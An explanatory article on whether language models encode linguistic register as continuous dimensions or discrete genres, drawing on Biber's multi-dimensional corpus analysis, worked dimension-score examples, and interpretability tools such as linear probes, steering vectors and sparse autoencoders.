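# Register in language models: continuous dimensions or discrete genres

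## What register is, and what it means for a model to track it

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation, news reporting or academic prose. People switch registers all day, and they can put much the same message into several. Here is the news that a boiler will arrive late, first as a text to a friend, then as a line in a local paper, then as a clause in a contract:

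- ugh, boiler's not coming till friday now. can you let them in?
- Delivery of the town hall's replacement boiler will take place on Friday, two days later than planned, a council spokesman said on Monday.
- The Supplier shall deliver the replacement boiler to the Town Hall on Friday 12 June, and that date shall replace the delivery date in clause 4.

The boiler, the Friday and the delay stay the same, but nearly everything else changes. The text message has a contraction, a question and a "you", and the friend has to work out who "them" is. The news line has no "I" or "you", puts most of its content in nouns, and names a source. The clause is legally binding, so it uses "shall" twice and repeats "date" where "it" could be ambiguous.

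Language models can write contracts, sermons and chat messages, but it is much less clear what happens inside them as they do. Corpus linguists, who study language by counting things in large collections of text, have found that registers differ by degrees along a few continuous dimensions. A language model might represent register similarly, as positions along directions in its internal activity, or it might sort text into separate kinds. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary from linguistics and from the study of neural networks.

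### Register, genre and style

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features that are common in that situation, and the function that connects the two. A linguistic feature is anything countable in a text, such as contractions or past-tense verbs per thousand words. Their main example is conversation, where "I", "you" and questions are frequent because two people are talking to each other. All three are rare in news reports, since a reporter addresses nobody in particular and has no reason to describe her own feelings.

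Registers differ mostly in how often they use the same linguistic features. Two registers may both use nouns and pronouns, for example, but in different proportions. Very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Biber and Conrad also point out that the situation comes before the language. People use pronouns and questions because they are talking to someone, rather than looking for someone to talk to so that they can use them.

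Register varies within a single speaker, which distinguishes it from dialect. *Situating language register across the ages, languages, modalities, and cultural aspects* (Pescuma, Serova et al., 2023) gives the example of a student at a German university who asks a clerk for a *Formular* (a form) but calls the same document a *Wisch* (a scrap of paper) when talking to a friend.

Biber and Conrad treat genre and style as two other ways of looking at the same texts. An analyst of genre looks at the conventional structure of a whole text, such as how a letter opens and closes. Such markers may occur only once in a text, and convention explains them better than function does. An analyst of style counts frequent linguistic features, as an analyst of register does, but attributes them to the taste of an author or a period.

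Other linguists define these terms differently, and Biber has changed his own usage. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, notes that Biber used "genre" in 1988 and "register" by 1995, having concluded that the two could not be separated. Within systemic functional linguistics, a school that explains grammar by how people use it, J. R. Martin places genre above register, while Gunther Kress makes genre one component of register. Lee uses "register" for a text viewed as language and "genre" for the same text viewed as a member of a category that a culture recognises. On this view, wills, affidavits and courtroom debates are genres that draw on a legal register. Obituaries are a genre without a register of their own, because their language ranges from light to solemn.

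Computational work defines register even more loosely. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, complains that researchers often use "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably and often take whatever labels came with their corpus. Some reduce register to formality. A finding about "register" in a language model may therefore cover only formality, or only the categories that one corpus compiler chose.

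### From text to activations

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which one common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bat" may at first contain traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, but the traces of the animal may disappear if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

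Each layer adds to what is already there. Let $h_\ell$ stand for the vectors of the whole text after layer $\ell$, one vector per token. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention step, $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the feed-forward step, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after attention. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's activation.

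A language model's activations should reflect register, because a model that ignored it would predict the next word badly. After "The Supplier shall", for example, "deliver" is likely and "lol" is not. But register shows up in how often linguistic features occur over a stretch of text, whereas an activation belongs to a single token. Because attention carries information forward, a late token's activation can hold a good deal of information about the preceding text. A researcher can therefore use the last token's activation or average over many tokens, and the choice may well affect the result.

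### Directions, and how researchers find them

An activation is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the vector. A direction in that space is a fixed vector $\phi$, and the projection

$$s = \phi^{\top} h$$

measures how far an activation $h$ lies along it. Suppose some $\phi$ runs from contract-like text towards chat-like text. The message about the boiler would then give a high $s$ and the clause a low one. The direction need not line up with any single number in the vector, because nothing in the transformer's running total singles out individual entries.

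The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks encode concepts as directions of this kind. If it holds for a concept, the projection roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which only some concepts are encoded this way, from a strong version, in which all concepts are and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of their directions. The evidence favours the weak version. Linear methods work for a wide range of concepts, but researchers have also found concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces, or that follow a curve or a surface.

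Some properties need more than one direction. Placing the days of the week on a straight line, for example, puts Monday and Sunday furthest apart, although they are neighbours. A ring keeps them adjacent but needs at least two directions. Register could be a similar case. Even where a single direction works well, the model may also represent the property in other ways. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which researchers can steer with one direction without having shown that the model has no other representation of it.

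**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the text from an activation:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$. The function $g$ turns the raw scores into probabilities if the property is a category, and usually leaves them unchanged if the property is a number. For register, the target could be a genre label or a text's score on a corpus dimension. When the target is a single number, $W$ is a direction.

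A linear probe that predicts register well shows that the information is present in the model's activations in a form a linear rule can read, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have found a property other than register. Contracts mention suppliers and clauses, for example, so a probe could separate them from text messages by topic alone. Researchers often run a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels to see how much it can fit through capacity alone, but this does not rule out topic. Ruling out topic requires texts that match in subject and differ in register.

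**Steering vectors.** To test whether a direction matters to the model's behaviour, a researcher can intervene on it. A steering vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, goes into the activations at some layer while the model is generating text:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to compute $v$ is to take the mean activation over texts that have the property, such as text messages, and subtract the mean over texts that lack it, such as contracts. If the output becomes more conversational as $\alpha$ rises, the direction has a causal influence on register, which a probe alone cannot establish. This influence is still not an explanation, and Barez and colleagues caution that a vector that works for one model or task may fail on another, and that one intervention may affect several properties at once.

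**Sparse autoencoders.** Probes, and steering vectors built from contrasting texts, start from a property that somebody has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary and $z$ holds the amount of each item. The squared error penalises a poor reconstruction, and the term with $\lambda$ pushes most of the amounts to zero. Each dictionary item is an SAE feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

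A linguist's category may not correspond to a single SAE feature. In a failure that researchers call absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. For example, a feature for informal language might activate on informal messages except those that open with a slang greeting. A missing SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

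### What the question breaks into

Asking whether models hold register as dimensions or as genres runs together three matters that need separate evidence.

Probes can show whether register is readable from a model's activations. We should expect that it is, because activations hold plenty of information about the words the model has read, and crude word counts already separate many kinds of text. Argamon describes work by Teich and Fankhauser on journal articles from nine scientific fields, in which linear classifiers told the fields apart with 96% accuracy from the frequencies of distinctive nouns, and with 87% from verbs. Nouns carry topic at least as much as register, so topic confounds this result, as it does results from probes.

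*Is register graded or categorical inside the model?* Linguists have treated it both ways. Classification assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, while the multi-dimensional approach places it on several continuous scales. The two may be compatible. In *Reconceptualizing register in a continuous situational space*, Biber, Egbert and Keller hold that registers are culturally recognised categories but propose describing them in continuous terms. Argamon similarly suggests exploring register categories as regions within a space of dimensions. Research on human speakers gives little guidance, since Pescuma and colleagues found hardly any cognitive modelling of how people represent register.

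Texts that fall between familiar genres can help show whether a language model represents register as continuous dimensions or discrete genres. The activations for a chatty news column might lie partway between those for chat and those for news, or they might cluster with one of the two. A probe that correctly classifies clear examples of each genre can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because it would succeed in either case.

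*Do the model's main axes match those of corpus linguistics?* Biber found his dimensions by factor analysis, a statistical method that picks out linguistic features that rise and fall together across texts. The first dimension runs from involved production, which is interactive and full of verbs and pronouns, to informational production, which is dense with nouns. If activations carry enough information about a text, a regression will find a direction that predicts its score on that dimension, just as it would probably find one for average word length. Showing a match requires finding the axes along which activations vary most with register, without using Biber's dimensions, and then checking that they line up with his. Register could be readable and graded in the activations and still fail this test, because the activations could vary mainly along axes that linguists have not named.

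In 2019, Argamon suggested but did not carry out a comparison of this sort. Comparing Biber's multi-dimensional model with the "internal representations learned by style transfer neural networks" might help show how a representation of language can usefully reflect differences of situation. Those networks rewrote sentences from one style into another, for example between Shakespeare's English and a modern version, and were not general-purpose language models. Since then, no published study appears to have fitted Biber's dimension scores directly to a language model's activations. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from work on related properties such as formality, and from counts of linguistic features in the text that models write.

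## How corpus linguistics measures register as dimensions

A single linguistic feature is a poor guide to register. Contractions are common in conversation, but they are also common in the dialogue of novels and may appear in a formal letter. By the early 1980s several linguists had argued for looking at sets of features that occur together. Wallace Chafe proposed two such sets in 1982, one ranging from detached to involved language, but he chose the features in each by intuition.

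Douglas Biber, then a doctoral student in California, wanted to use statistics to identify the sets of linguistic features. In *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, Biber (2014) recalls that he counted grammatical features by hand for a pilot study and first heard of a corpus in 1983, when his supervisor read an article about one. He also credits a 1960 paper in which John Carroll counted 39 linguistic variables in 150 short passages and used factor analysis to reduce them to six "vectors of prose style". Biber's dissertation applied the same statistics to 41 linguistic features, and his 1988 book applied them to 67. Most linguists treat the book as the first multi-dimensional analysis, as his method is now called.

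### Counting

For his 1988 study, Biber combined two existing collections of British English, according to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*. The LOB Corpus contains about 500 written texts from 15 genres, including press reportage, official documents and several kinds of fiction. The London-Lund Corpus contains 87 spoken texts, from telephone calls to prepared speeches. Biber added personal and professional letters, which neither collection had.

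A program then tagged the words for grammar and counted the 67 linguistic features. Some are simple, such as past-tense verbs. Others depend on syntax, such as *that*-deletion, where a speaker says "I think he left" rather than "I think that he left". Three are classes of verbs grouped by meaning: private verbs express mental states ("think", "know"), public verbs report speech ("say", "explain"), and suasive verbs express an attempt to bring something about ("demand", "propose").

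Most of the counts become rates per thousand words, so that long and short texts are comparable. (Average word length and the type/token ratio, which measures how varied the vocabulary is, need no such conversion.) A rate measures how often a reader or listener encounters a feature, which can differ greatly from how often writers or speakers choose it over an alternative. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber 2012) illustrates the difference with samples of 1,000 *that*-clauses each. Academic writers kept the word "that" in 94% of them, and speakers in conversation in only 14%. But the rate of "that" after a verb is only somewhat lower in conversation than in academic prose, because speakers use many more *that*-clauses, and the rate in newspapers is far higher than in either.

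### From counts to factors

Counting produces a large table with a row for each text and a column for each linguistic feature. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between columns. If texts with many contractions also tend to have many second-person pronouns and few nouns, one underlying quantity might account for all three. Writing $z_j$ for the standardised rate of linguistic feature $j$ in a text, the model is

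$$z_j = \sum_{k} \lambda_{jk} f_k + \varepsilon_j$$

where $f_k$ is the text's value on factor $k$, the loading $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly the linguistic feature goes with that factor, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever the factors leave over. The analyst decides how many factors to keep, usually by plotting how much each further one contributes and stopping where the curve flattens. Biber kept seven.

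The loadings have no unique solution, however. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model's correlation matrix is $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$, where $\Lambda$ collects the loadings and $\Psi$ the leftover variances. For any rotation matrix $Q$,

$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

so a rotated set of factors fits exactly as well. Analysts choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, in which each linguistic feature loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Biber used a method called Promax, which also lets the factors correlate.

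The correlations between linguistic features determine the space that the factors span, but researchers choose the axes within it to make the loadings tidy. A language model's activations could therefore vary with register across the same space but along different axes. Matching directions in the model to Biber's dimensions one at a time would then understate the agreement, so comparing the whole spaces would be fairer.

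The analyst uses judgement to name each factor, deciding what communicative function the linguistic features with high loadings share and checking that interpretation against the genres that score high and low. The table gives the six factors that Biber interpreted, with loadings from the University of Bamberg. A feature that loads on two factors appears only under the one where its loading is larger.

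| Corpus dimension | Strongest at the high end | Strongest at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | private verbs .96, *that*-deletion .91, contractions .90, present-tense verbs .86, second-person pronouns .86 | nouns −.80, word length −.58, prepositions −.54, type/token ratio −.54 |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | past-tense verbs .90, third-person pronouns .73, perfect aspect .48, public verbs .43 | none of its own |
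| 3. Elaborated versus situation-dependent reference | *wh*- relative clauses on object positions .63, constructions such as "the way in which" .61 | time adverbials −.60, place adverbials −.49 |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion versus its absence | infinitives .76, prediction modals ("will", "would") .54, suasive verbs .49, conditional clauses .47, necessity modals ("must", "should") .46 | none of its own |
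| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract style | conjuncts ("however", "therefore") .48, agentless passives .43 | none of its own |
| 6. Informational elaboration in real time versus its absence | *that*-clauses after verbs .56, demonstratives .55 | none of its own |

The first dimension has 28 linguistic features of its own, far more than any other. Speakers use pronouns and questions to address someone, private verbs and emphatics to express feelings, and contractions and omitted words to save time. By contrast, nouns, prepositions and long words pack in information. This contrast reflects both the speaker's purpose and whether there is time to edit. The two usually go together, but not always. Interviews are meant to convey information but happen in real time, and they score between conversation and academic prose.

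Dimension 2 largely measures storytelling in the past tense. Dimension 3 separates texts that spell out what they refer to from those that rely on the surroundings, such as a football commentary with its "just below us here". Dimension 4 counts the grammar of urging and arguing, so a text can be persuasive and still score low. Press reviews, for example, are full of opinions but come near the bottom. The sixth factor has only four linguistic features of its own, and researchers often leave it out. A seventh, for academic hedging with verbs such as "seem", was even weaker.

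### Scoring a text

Loadings describe linguistic features, so placing a text on a dimension takes one more step. The analyst standardises each rate by subtracting the mean across the corpus and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation above average, and a rare linguistic feature counts for as much as a common one. The dimension score, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains, is the sum for the linguistic features with positive loadings minus the sum for those with negative ones:

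$$D_k = \sum_{j \in P_k} \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} \;-\; \sum_{j \in N_k} \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the text's rate for linguistic feature $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation in the corpus, and $P_k$ and $N_k$ are the positive and negative sets. The size of a feature's loading determines only whether the feature is included in the sum, so private verbs at .96 and stranded prepositions at .43 carry equal weight.

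Take this invented message of 40 words:

> I don't think the boiler's coming now. You know they're hopeless. Can you ask Mum for the key and wait in the kitchen on Friday? I'll ring the shop in the morning and I'll tell you if it changes again.

The next table uses five of the 28 linguistic features on Dimension 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The means and standard deviations are invented round numbers, not Biber's.

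| Linguistic feature | Count | Per 1,000 words | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 5 | 125 | 15 | 20 | +5.5 |
| Second-person pronouns | 3 | 75 | 10 | 13 | +5.0 |
| Private verbs | 2 | 50 | 20 | 10 | +3.0 |
| Nouns | 7 | 175 | 180 | 50 | −0.1 |
| Prepositions | 4 | 100 | 110 | 25 | −0.4 |

The partial score is 5.5 + 5.0 + 3.0 − (−0.1) − (−0.4) = 14.0, well towards the involved end. Nouns and prepositions are slightly rarer than average, so their scores are negative, and subtracting them raises the total by 0.5.

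Dimension scores are also unstable for short texts. In the example, changing "Can you ask Mum" to "Can they ask Mum" removes one second-person pronoun and lowers the score by almost two points. The same change would barely affect the score of a 2,000-word text. The scores describe fairly long stretches of text, so anyone predicting them from a model's activations has to decide how much text each score should cover.

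A dimension score is a weighted sum of rates plus a constant. Each corpus dimension is therefore a direction in the space of linguistic features, and each score is a position along it, just as a linear probe's output is a position along a direction in activation space. This similarity makes the comparison with language models natural, but it comes from the arithmetic and is not evidence that models work this way.

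Averaging the scores of all the texts in a genre gives the genre's position. These are approximate positions from the scales that the University of Bamberg reproduces:

| Genre | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face conversation | 35 | −0.5 | −4 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Romance fiction | 4.5 | 7 | −4 | 2 | −3 |
| Broadcasts | −4.5 | −3.5 | −9 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
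| Press reportage | −15 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Academic prose | −15 | −2.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Official documents | −18 | −3 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The columns have different scales because Dimension 1 adds up 28 linguistic features and Dimension 2 only six. Conversation's score of 35 on Dimension 1 is therefore not five times as extreme as romance fiction's 7 on Dimension 2.

Press reportage and academic prose have the same position on the first dimension but differ on the second, third and fifth. The first dimension also does not separate speech from writing, since personal letters score close to 20, about the same as spontaneous speeches and far above broadcasts.

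### How much the genre label already tells you

Genre means hide the spread within each genre. To find out how much of the variation lies between genres, researchers divide the between-genre variation by the total:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{D}_g - \bar{D})^2}{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D})^2}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of texts in genre $g$, $\bar{D}_g$ is their mean score, and $\bar{D}$ is the mean over all texts. A value of 1 would mean that every text sits exactly on its genre's mean.

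In the figures usually quoted from Biber's 1988 book, genre explains about 84% of the variance in Dimension 1 scores and about 17% in scores for overt persuasion. Suppose a language model stored nothing about register except a genre label, and a researcher predicted each text's score as the mean for its genre. The correlation between predicted and actual scores would be $\sqrt{\eta^2}$, where $\eta^2$ is the share of variance explained by genre. That is about 0.92 for Dimension 1 and about 0.41 for persuasion. A probe that recovers Dimension 1 with a correlation of 0.9 across mixed genres could therefore be detecting only genre. On persuasion, a probe that did much better than 0.41 would have to be picking up differences between texts of the same genre.

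Dimension 1 is the best-established dimension, but in a corpus of mixed genres it is the least useful for telling continuous dimensions from discrete genres. Testing within a single genre, or on a dimension where genre labels explain little of the variation, avoids this problem.

Some of the variation in persuasion scores within genres must be noise. Dimension 4, which measures persuasion, is calculated from six linguistic features, several of them infrequent, and a short text may contain two conditional clauses or none by chance. A probe could fail to predict these scores because they are unreliable, even if the model represents persuasion as a matter of degree.

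The low figure may also be peculiar to the 1988 study. Costa and Berber Sardinha, in *Dimensions of Register Variation in Contemporary German*, analysed about 3,000 texts from 52 registers and found five dimensions. Register accounted for 78%, 74%, 54%, 53% and 49% of the variance on them, and the 54% is for a dimension they named "overt expression of persuasion". The comparison is inexact because the German dimension shares infinitives and conditional clauses with the English one but adds relative pronouns, reflexive pronouns and abstract nouns. Its top scorers are horoscopes and political speeches, which the 1988 corpus had no categories for. Finer register categories also tend to raise the share of variance explained. For a probe, it is therefore better to compute $\eta^2$ on the texts being used than to borrow a figure.

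At least some of the variation within registers is systematic. In *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, Gracheva (2023) used a corpus unusually well suited to studying this, in which 112 people from a range of social backgrounds wrote or spoke in seven registers, including emails, essays, text messages and business memos. Register accounted for a large share of the variation in dimension scores, while age, gender and individual authorship explained no additional variation. Within a register, scores varied with small differences in purpose and topic, so two emails with different purposes differ in much the same way as two registers do, but to a lesser degree.

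Egbert, Biber and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible result in *Register and the dual nature of functional correspondence* by rating the situation of each text on continuous scales. These ratings and register categories together accounted for more of the linguistic variation than either did alone.

### A continuum with crowded places

These results fit the view that register is continuous and that names such as "email" label parts of it. Biber and colleagues took this view further with a corpus of web documents. They applied the statistics of multi-dimensional analysis to ratings of each document's situation, instead of its grammar, to place the documents in a continuous space of situations. Analysts can then measure how well defined a register is. The method also allows for documents that fit no register the culture has named, which a scheme that requires a genre label for every text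 would misdescribe.

The best evidence for categories also comes from Biber. In *A typology of English texts* (1989), he ignored genre labels and grouped texts by their scores on five dimensions. He found eight groups, which he called text types and gave names such as "learned exposition", "informational interaction" and "involved persuasion". A text type need not match a genre. For example, an academic article that recounts an expedition may be closer to narrative in its language.

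Biber held that texts vary continuously, but that only a few combinations of scores are common, with fewer texts in between. He treated the eight types as prototypes of the common combinations, not as proof that texts come in separate kinds.

*A text typology of social media* scored 60,000 posts from six platforms on three dimensions, then grouped them using k-means, a common clustering method. This can hardly settle whether the types are discrete, because k-means divides any set of points into as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not there are gaps between them. Showing that the types are discrete would require evidence that the regions between clusters contain fewer posts than a smooth distribution would produce.

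The text that language models train on is therefore already clustered by genre. If a model's activations also cluster by genre, the model might encode genres as discrete categories, or it might encode register along continuous dimensions and accurately reproduce the clusters in the text.

### Changing the corpus, the tagger and the language

Factor analysis can only find variation that the corpus contains, a limitation Biber accepts. He notes that some apparent differences between languages reflect which registers a corpus happened to include. He cites a Brazilian Portuguese study whose unusually broad corpus yielded a dimension of procedural discourse that mainly sets recipes apart. Without the recipes, that dimension would probably not have appeared. The six English dimensions similarly come from 23 mid-century British genres, which don't include web pages or text messages.

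Measurement is another weak point. According to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, other researchers have no access to Biber's own tagging program, though his 1988 appendix describes its rules in enough detail that Andrea Nini could rebuild that version. Rebuilding the rules also reproduces their oddities. In *Linguistic Features*, Le Foll complains that the list of place adverbials, which Biber took from a standard grammar, "inexplicably excludes" many items. Random errors of this kind mostly weaken correlations. Errors that depend on register are worse, because a tagger that mis-tags unpunctuated chat will misplace the whole genre. Researchers who score text messages or model output with rules written for edited prose should check a sample by hand.

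The most persuasive reply to both objections is that some dimensions recur even when the language, corpus and features change. Researchers have repeated the analysis on Somali, Korean, Spanish, Czech, Portuguese, Nukulaelae Tuvaluan and other languages, each time with a new corpus and list of linguistic features. Biber reports that two dimensions appeared in nearly all of these studies. One contrasts "oral" with "literate" language and is almost always the first factor, and the other is narrative. The oral/literate contrast appears even in corpora that contain only speech or only writing, so it can't simply be a by-product of mixing the two.

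The grammatical differences between oral and literate language are also consistent, and they surprised many linguists. Oral language relies on clauses, including many dependent ones, while literate language builds its complexity inside noun phrases, so oral language isn't simpler in every way.

Other dimensions are specific to one language. Korean has a dimension of honorification because it has honorific forms. Somali has one for distanced, directive interaction, which distinguishes personal letters from other registers. German has one based on the first subjunctive, the verb form reporters use to attribute a claim without endorsing it. Television news and newspapers score highest on this dimension.

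Costa and Berber Sardinha also found that Biber's first dimension splits in two in German. Conversation, interviews and institutional talk score highest on one of the resulting dimensions, which reflects speech planned on the spot and whose strongest features are conversational particles and discourse markers. Song lyrics, comedy and scripted series score highest on the other, which has first- and second-person pronouns and imperatives. Scriptwriters address somebody without composing in real time, so a corpus with enough scripts can separate direct address from real-time composition, which usually occur together. A language model trained on both kinds of text could well represent the two separately, in which case a single "involvement" direction would combine them.

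I would give the agreement across languages slightly less weight because the studies are not fully independent. Researchers usually start from Biber's list of linguistic features, and Costa and Berber Sardinha consulted earlier interpretations when they named their factors. Dimensions with the same name can also differ in content, as with persuasion. The contrast between oral and literate language is still well supported, because both its name and its linguistic features are similar across languages. The evidence for a narrative dimension is nearly as strong. The evidence that the remaining English dimensions apply to register in general is much weaker.

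### Neurobiber

Applying these methods to a language model requires scoring a very large number of texts, and grammatical parsing is slow. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents two tools. BiberPlus is a rule-based program that parses a text and uses hand-written patterns to count 96 linguistic features, which are Biber's 67 plus later additions such as emojis and hashtags. Neurobiber is a neural network trained to imitate BiberPlus.

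To train the network, Alkiek and colleagues split text from Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, news sites, novels and mailing lists into 100-token chunks and used BiberPlus to record which of the 96 linguistic features appeared in each. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, on about 32 million chunks to predict the presence or absence of all 96 features at once. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed features and false alarms, was 0.97 out of 1 on unseen chunks. The model processes about 117,000 tokens a second, about 56 times the speed of an existing tagger.

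The 0.97 measures agreement with BiberPlus, not with a human linguist, so even perfect agreement would reproduce any errors in BiberPlus's rules.

The restriction to presence or absence is a more serious problem. Suppose a 500-token text contains ten contractions, all of them in two of its five chunks. BiberPlus can report either a rate of 2 per 100 tokens or the fraction of chunks that contain a contraction, which is 0.4. Neurobiber learned to predict only the second kind of measure. That is still enough to distinguish chatty text from formal text by its contractions, but it's nearly useless for nouns, because almost every 100-token chunk contains one. Judging by the published counts for each linguistic feature, the same is true of prepositions and attributive adjectives. These three features account for most of the informational end of Dimension 1, which depends on how many of them a text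 contains.

This may be one reason Neurobiber only partly recovers Biber's dimensions. Alkiek and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to its output on a corpus of web registers. The second component ran from discussion forums to technical reports and encyclopedia articles, much like Biber's Dimension 1. The first combined narrative with personal opinion, which Biber's analysis had separated. Alkiek and colleagues present this as a replication, but they used a different corpus, a different statistical method and binary data, so only the match on the second component is worth relying on. BiberPlus is slower but produces actual counts, which makes it the better choice for dimension scores in Biber's sense.

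Neurobiber is a transformer, but its accuracy is weak evidence that transformers hold these linguistic features in their activations. Fine-tuning changed RoBERTa's weights specifically to produce the tags, and an ordinary language model has had no such training. To test what an ordinary model's activations contain, researchers need to keep its weights fixed and train only the probe.

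## How continuous and discrete representations would differ

Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand texts from many genres through a language model and records one activation vector per text. Each text becomes a point in a space with thousands of axes. The arrangement of the points depends on how the model represents register, and each possible arrangement implies different results for probes, texts that fall between genres, and steering.

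### Four arrangements

Discrete representations of register might form separate clusters, one per genre, with empty space between them. Something close to this happens in networks trained to classify. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts that the representations of each category converge on a single point by the final layer, an effect known as neural collapse. Later work found a similar pattern in language models by treating next-word prediction as classification, but the categories there are words. Language models aren't trained to name a text's genre, so there is less reason to expect tight clusters for register.

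A second possibility is a simplex, which is a line segment if it has two corners, a triangle if it has three and a tetrahedron if it has four. If the corners are genres, every point inside corresponds to a set of weights that add up to 1:

$$h \approx \sum_g p_g v_g$$

where $v_g$ is the corner for genre $g$ and $p_g$ is its weight. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form simplices in the language model Gemma, and they estimated representations for 957 concepts from the dictionary database WordNet.

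*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated that analysis with five nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated objects, and then with a random matrix in place of the trained one, and found simplices both times. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and in a space with thousands of axes almost any small set of points forms a simplex. Genre averages would therefore form one however the model represented genre, so it is more useful to know whether individual texts lie at the corners or fill the space between them.

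The third arrangement is a straight axis, with each text at its own position. A simplex with two corners is also a straight line, so an experiment with only conversation and academic prose can't distinguish the two arrangements. Adding personal letters could distinguish them, because letters fall between the other two registers on Biber's first dimension. The letters would lie on the line from conversation to academic prose if the arrangement were an axis, but would have their own corner off that line if it were a simplex.

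Finally, the points could vary continuously but lie on a curve or a curved surface. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a ring in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Modell and colleagues on when such shapes arise. If a concept maps continuously and one-to-one onto its representation, the two have the same topology, so a line may bend but cannot close into a ring. If activations also become less similar as distance in the concept grows, at least locally, then distances in the concept can be recovered from path lengths along the curve. Conversation, letters and academic prose could then be in the right order and correctly spaced along the curve, even if no single straight direction measured the spacing correctly.

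Engels and colleagues also give definitions that help to separate these cases. They call a representation a mixture if it splits into parts that are never active together, and their example is a code for the breed of a dog. It is separable if it splits into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might. Genres stored as one label per text would be a mixture, and Biber's dimensions would be separable to the extent that they are independent. A ring is neither. To measure how far a representation $f$ is a mixture, they look for the projection that puts as many points as possible close to zero:

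$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

With ten equally common genres at ten corners, a projection that singles out one genre puts the other 90% of texts at zero, so the index is 0.9. For a bell-shaped continuum with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the index is about 0.08. The index for real texts would fall between these values, partly because the texts themselves cluster around a few combinations of dimension scores.

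Finding a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for each genre would not show whether the model represents register as discrete genres or continuous dimensions, because an SAE has to describe a curve by dividing it into pieces. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model counts characters in a line of text, points out that a set of discrete SAE features and a continuous curve can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of the same thing.

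| Arrangement | Linear probe for a dimension score | Text between two genres | Steering to the midpoint of two genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | recovers genre means, nothing finer | joins one cluster | output jumps from one genre to the other, or breaks down |
| Simplex of genres | recovers a weighted average of genre means | lies between corners while the genre is uncertain | some continuations in one genre, some in the other |
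| Straight axis | recovers scores, within genres too | lies at its own score | a coherent middle register |
| Curved surface | works over short ranges, less well over the whole | lies at its own place on the surface | distorted output, unless the steering follows the curve |

The predictions about steering need the most care, because a gradual change of register under steering need not mean that the model has a scale for register. It could instead reflect the fact that transformers are smooth functions, which often respond sensibly to inputs that no text could produce. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 how many fruits appear in a sentence that repeats "apple" four times, while reducing the attention weight on those tokens. The model's answer fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1, although its training data contained no fractional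 tokens.

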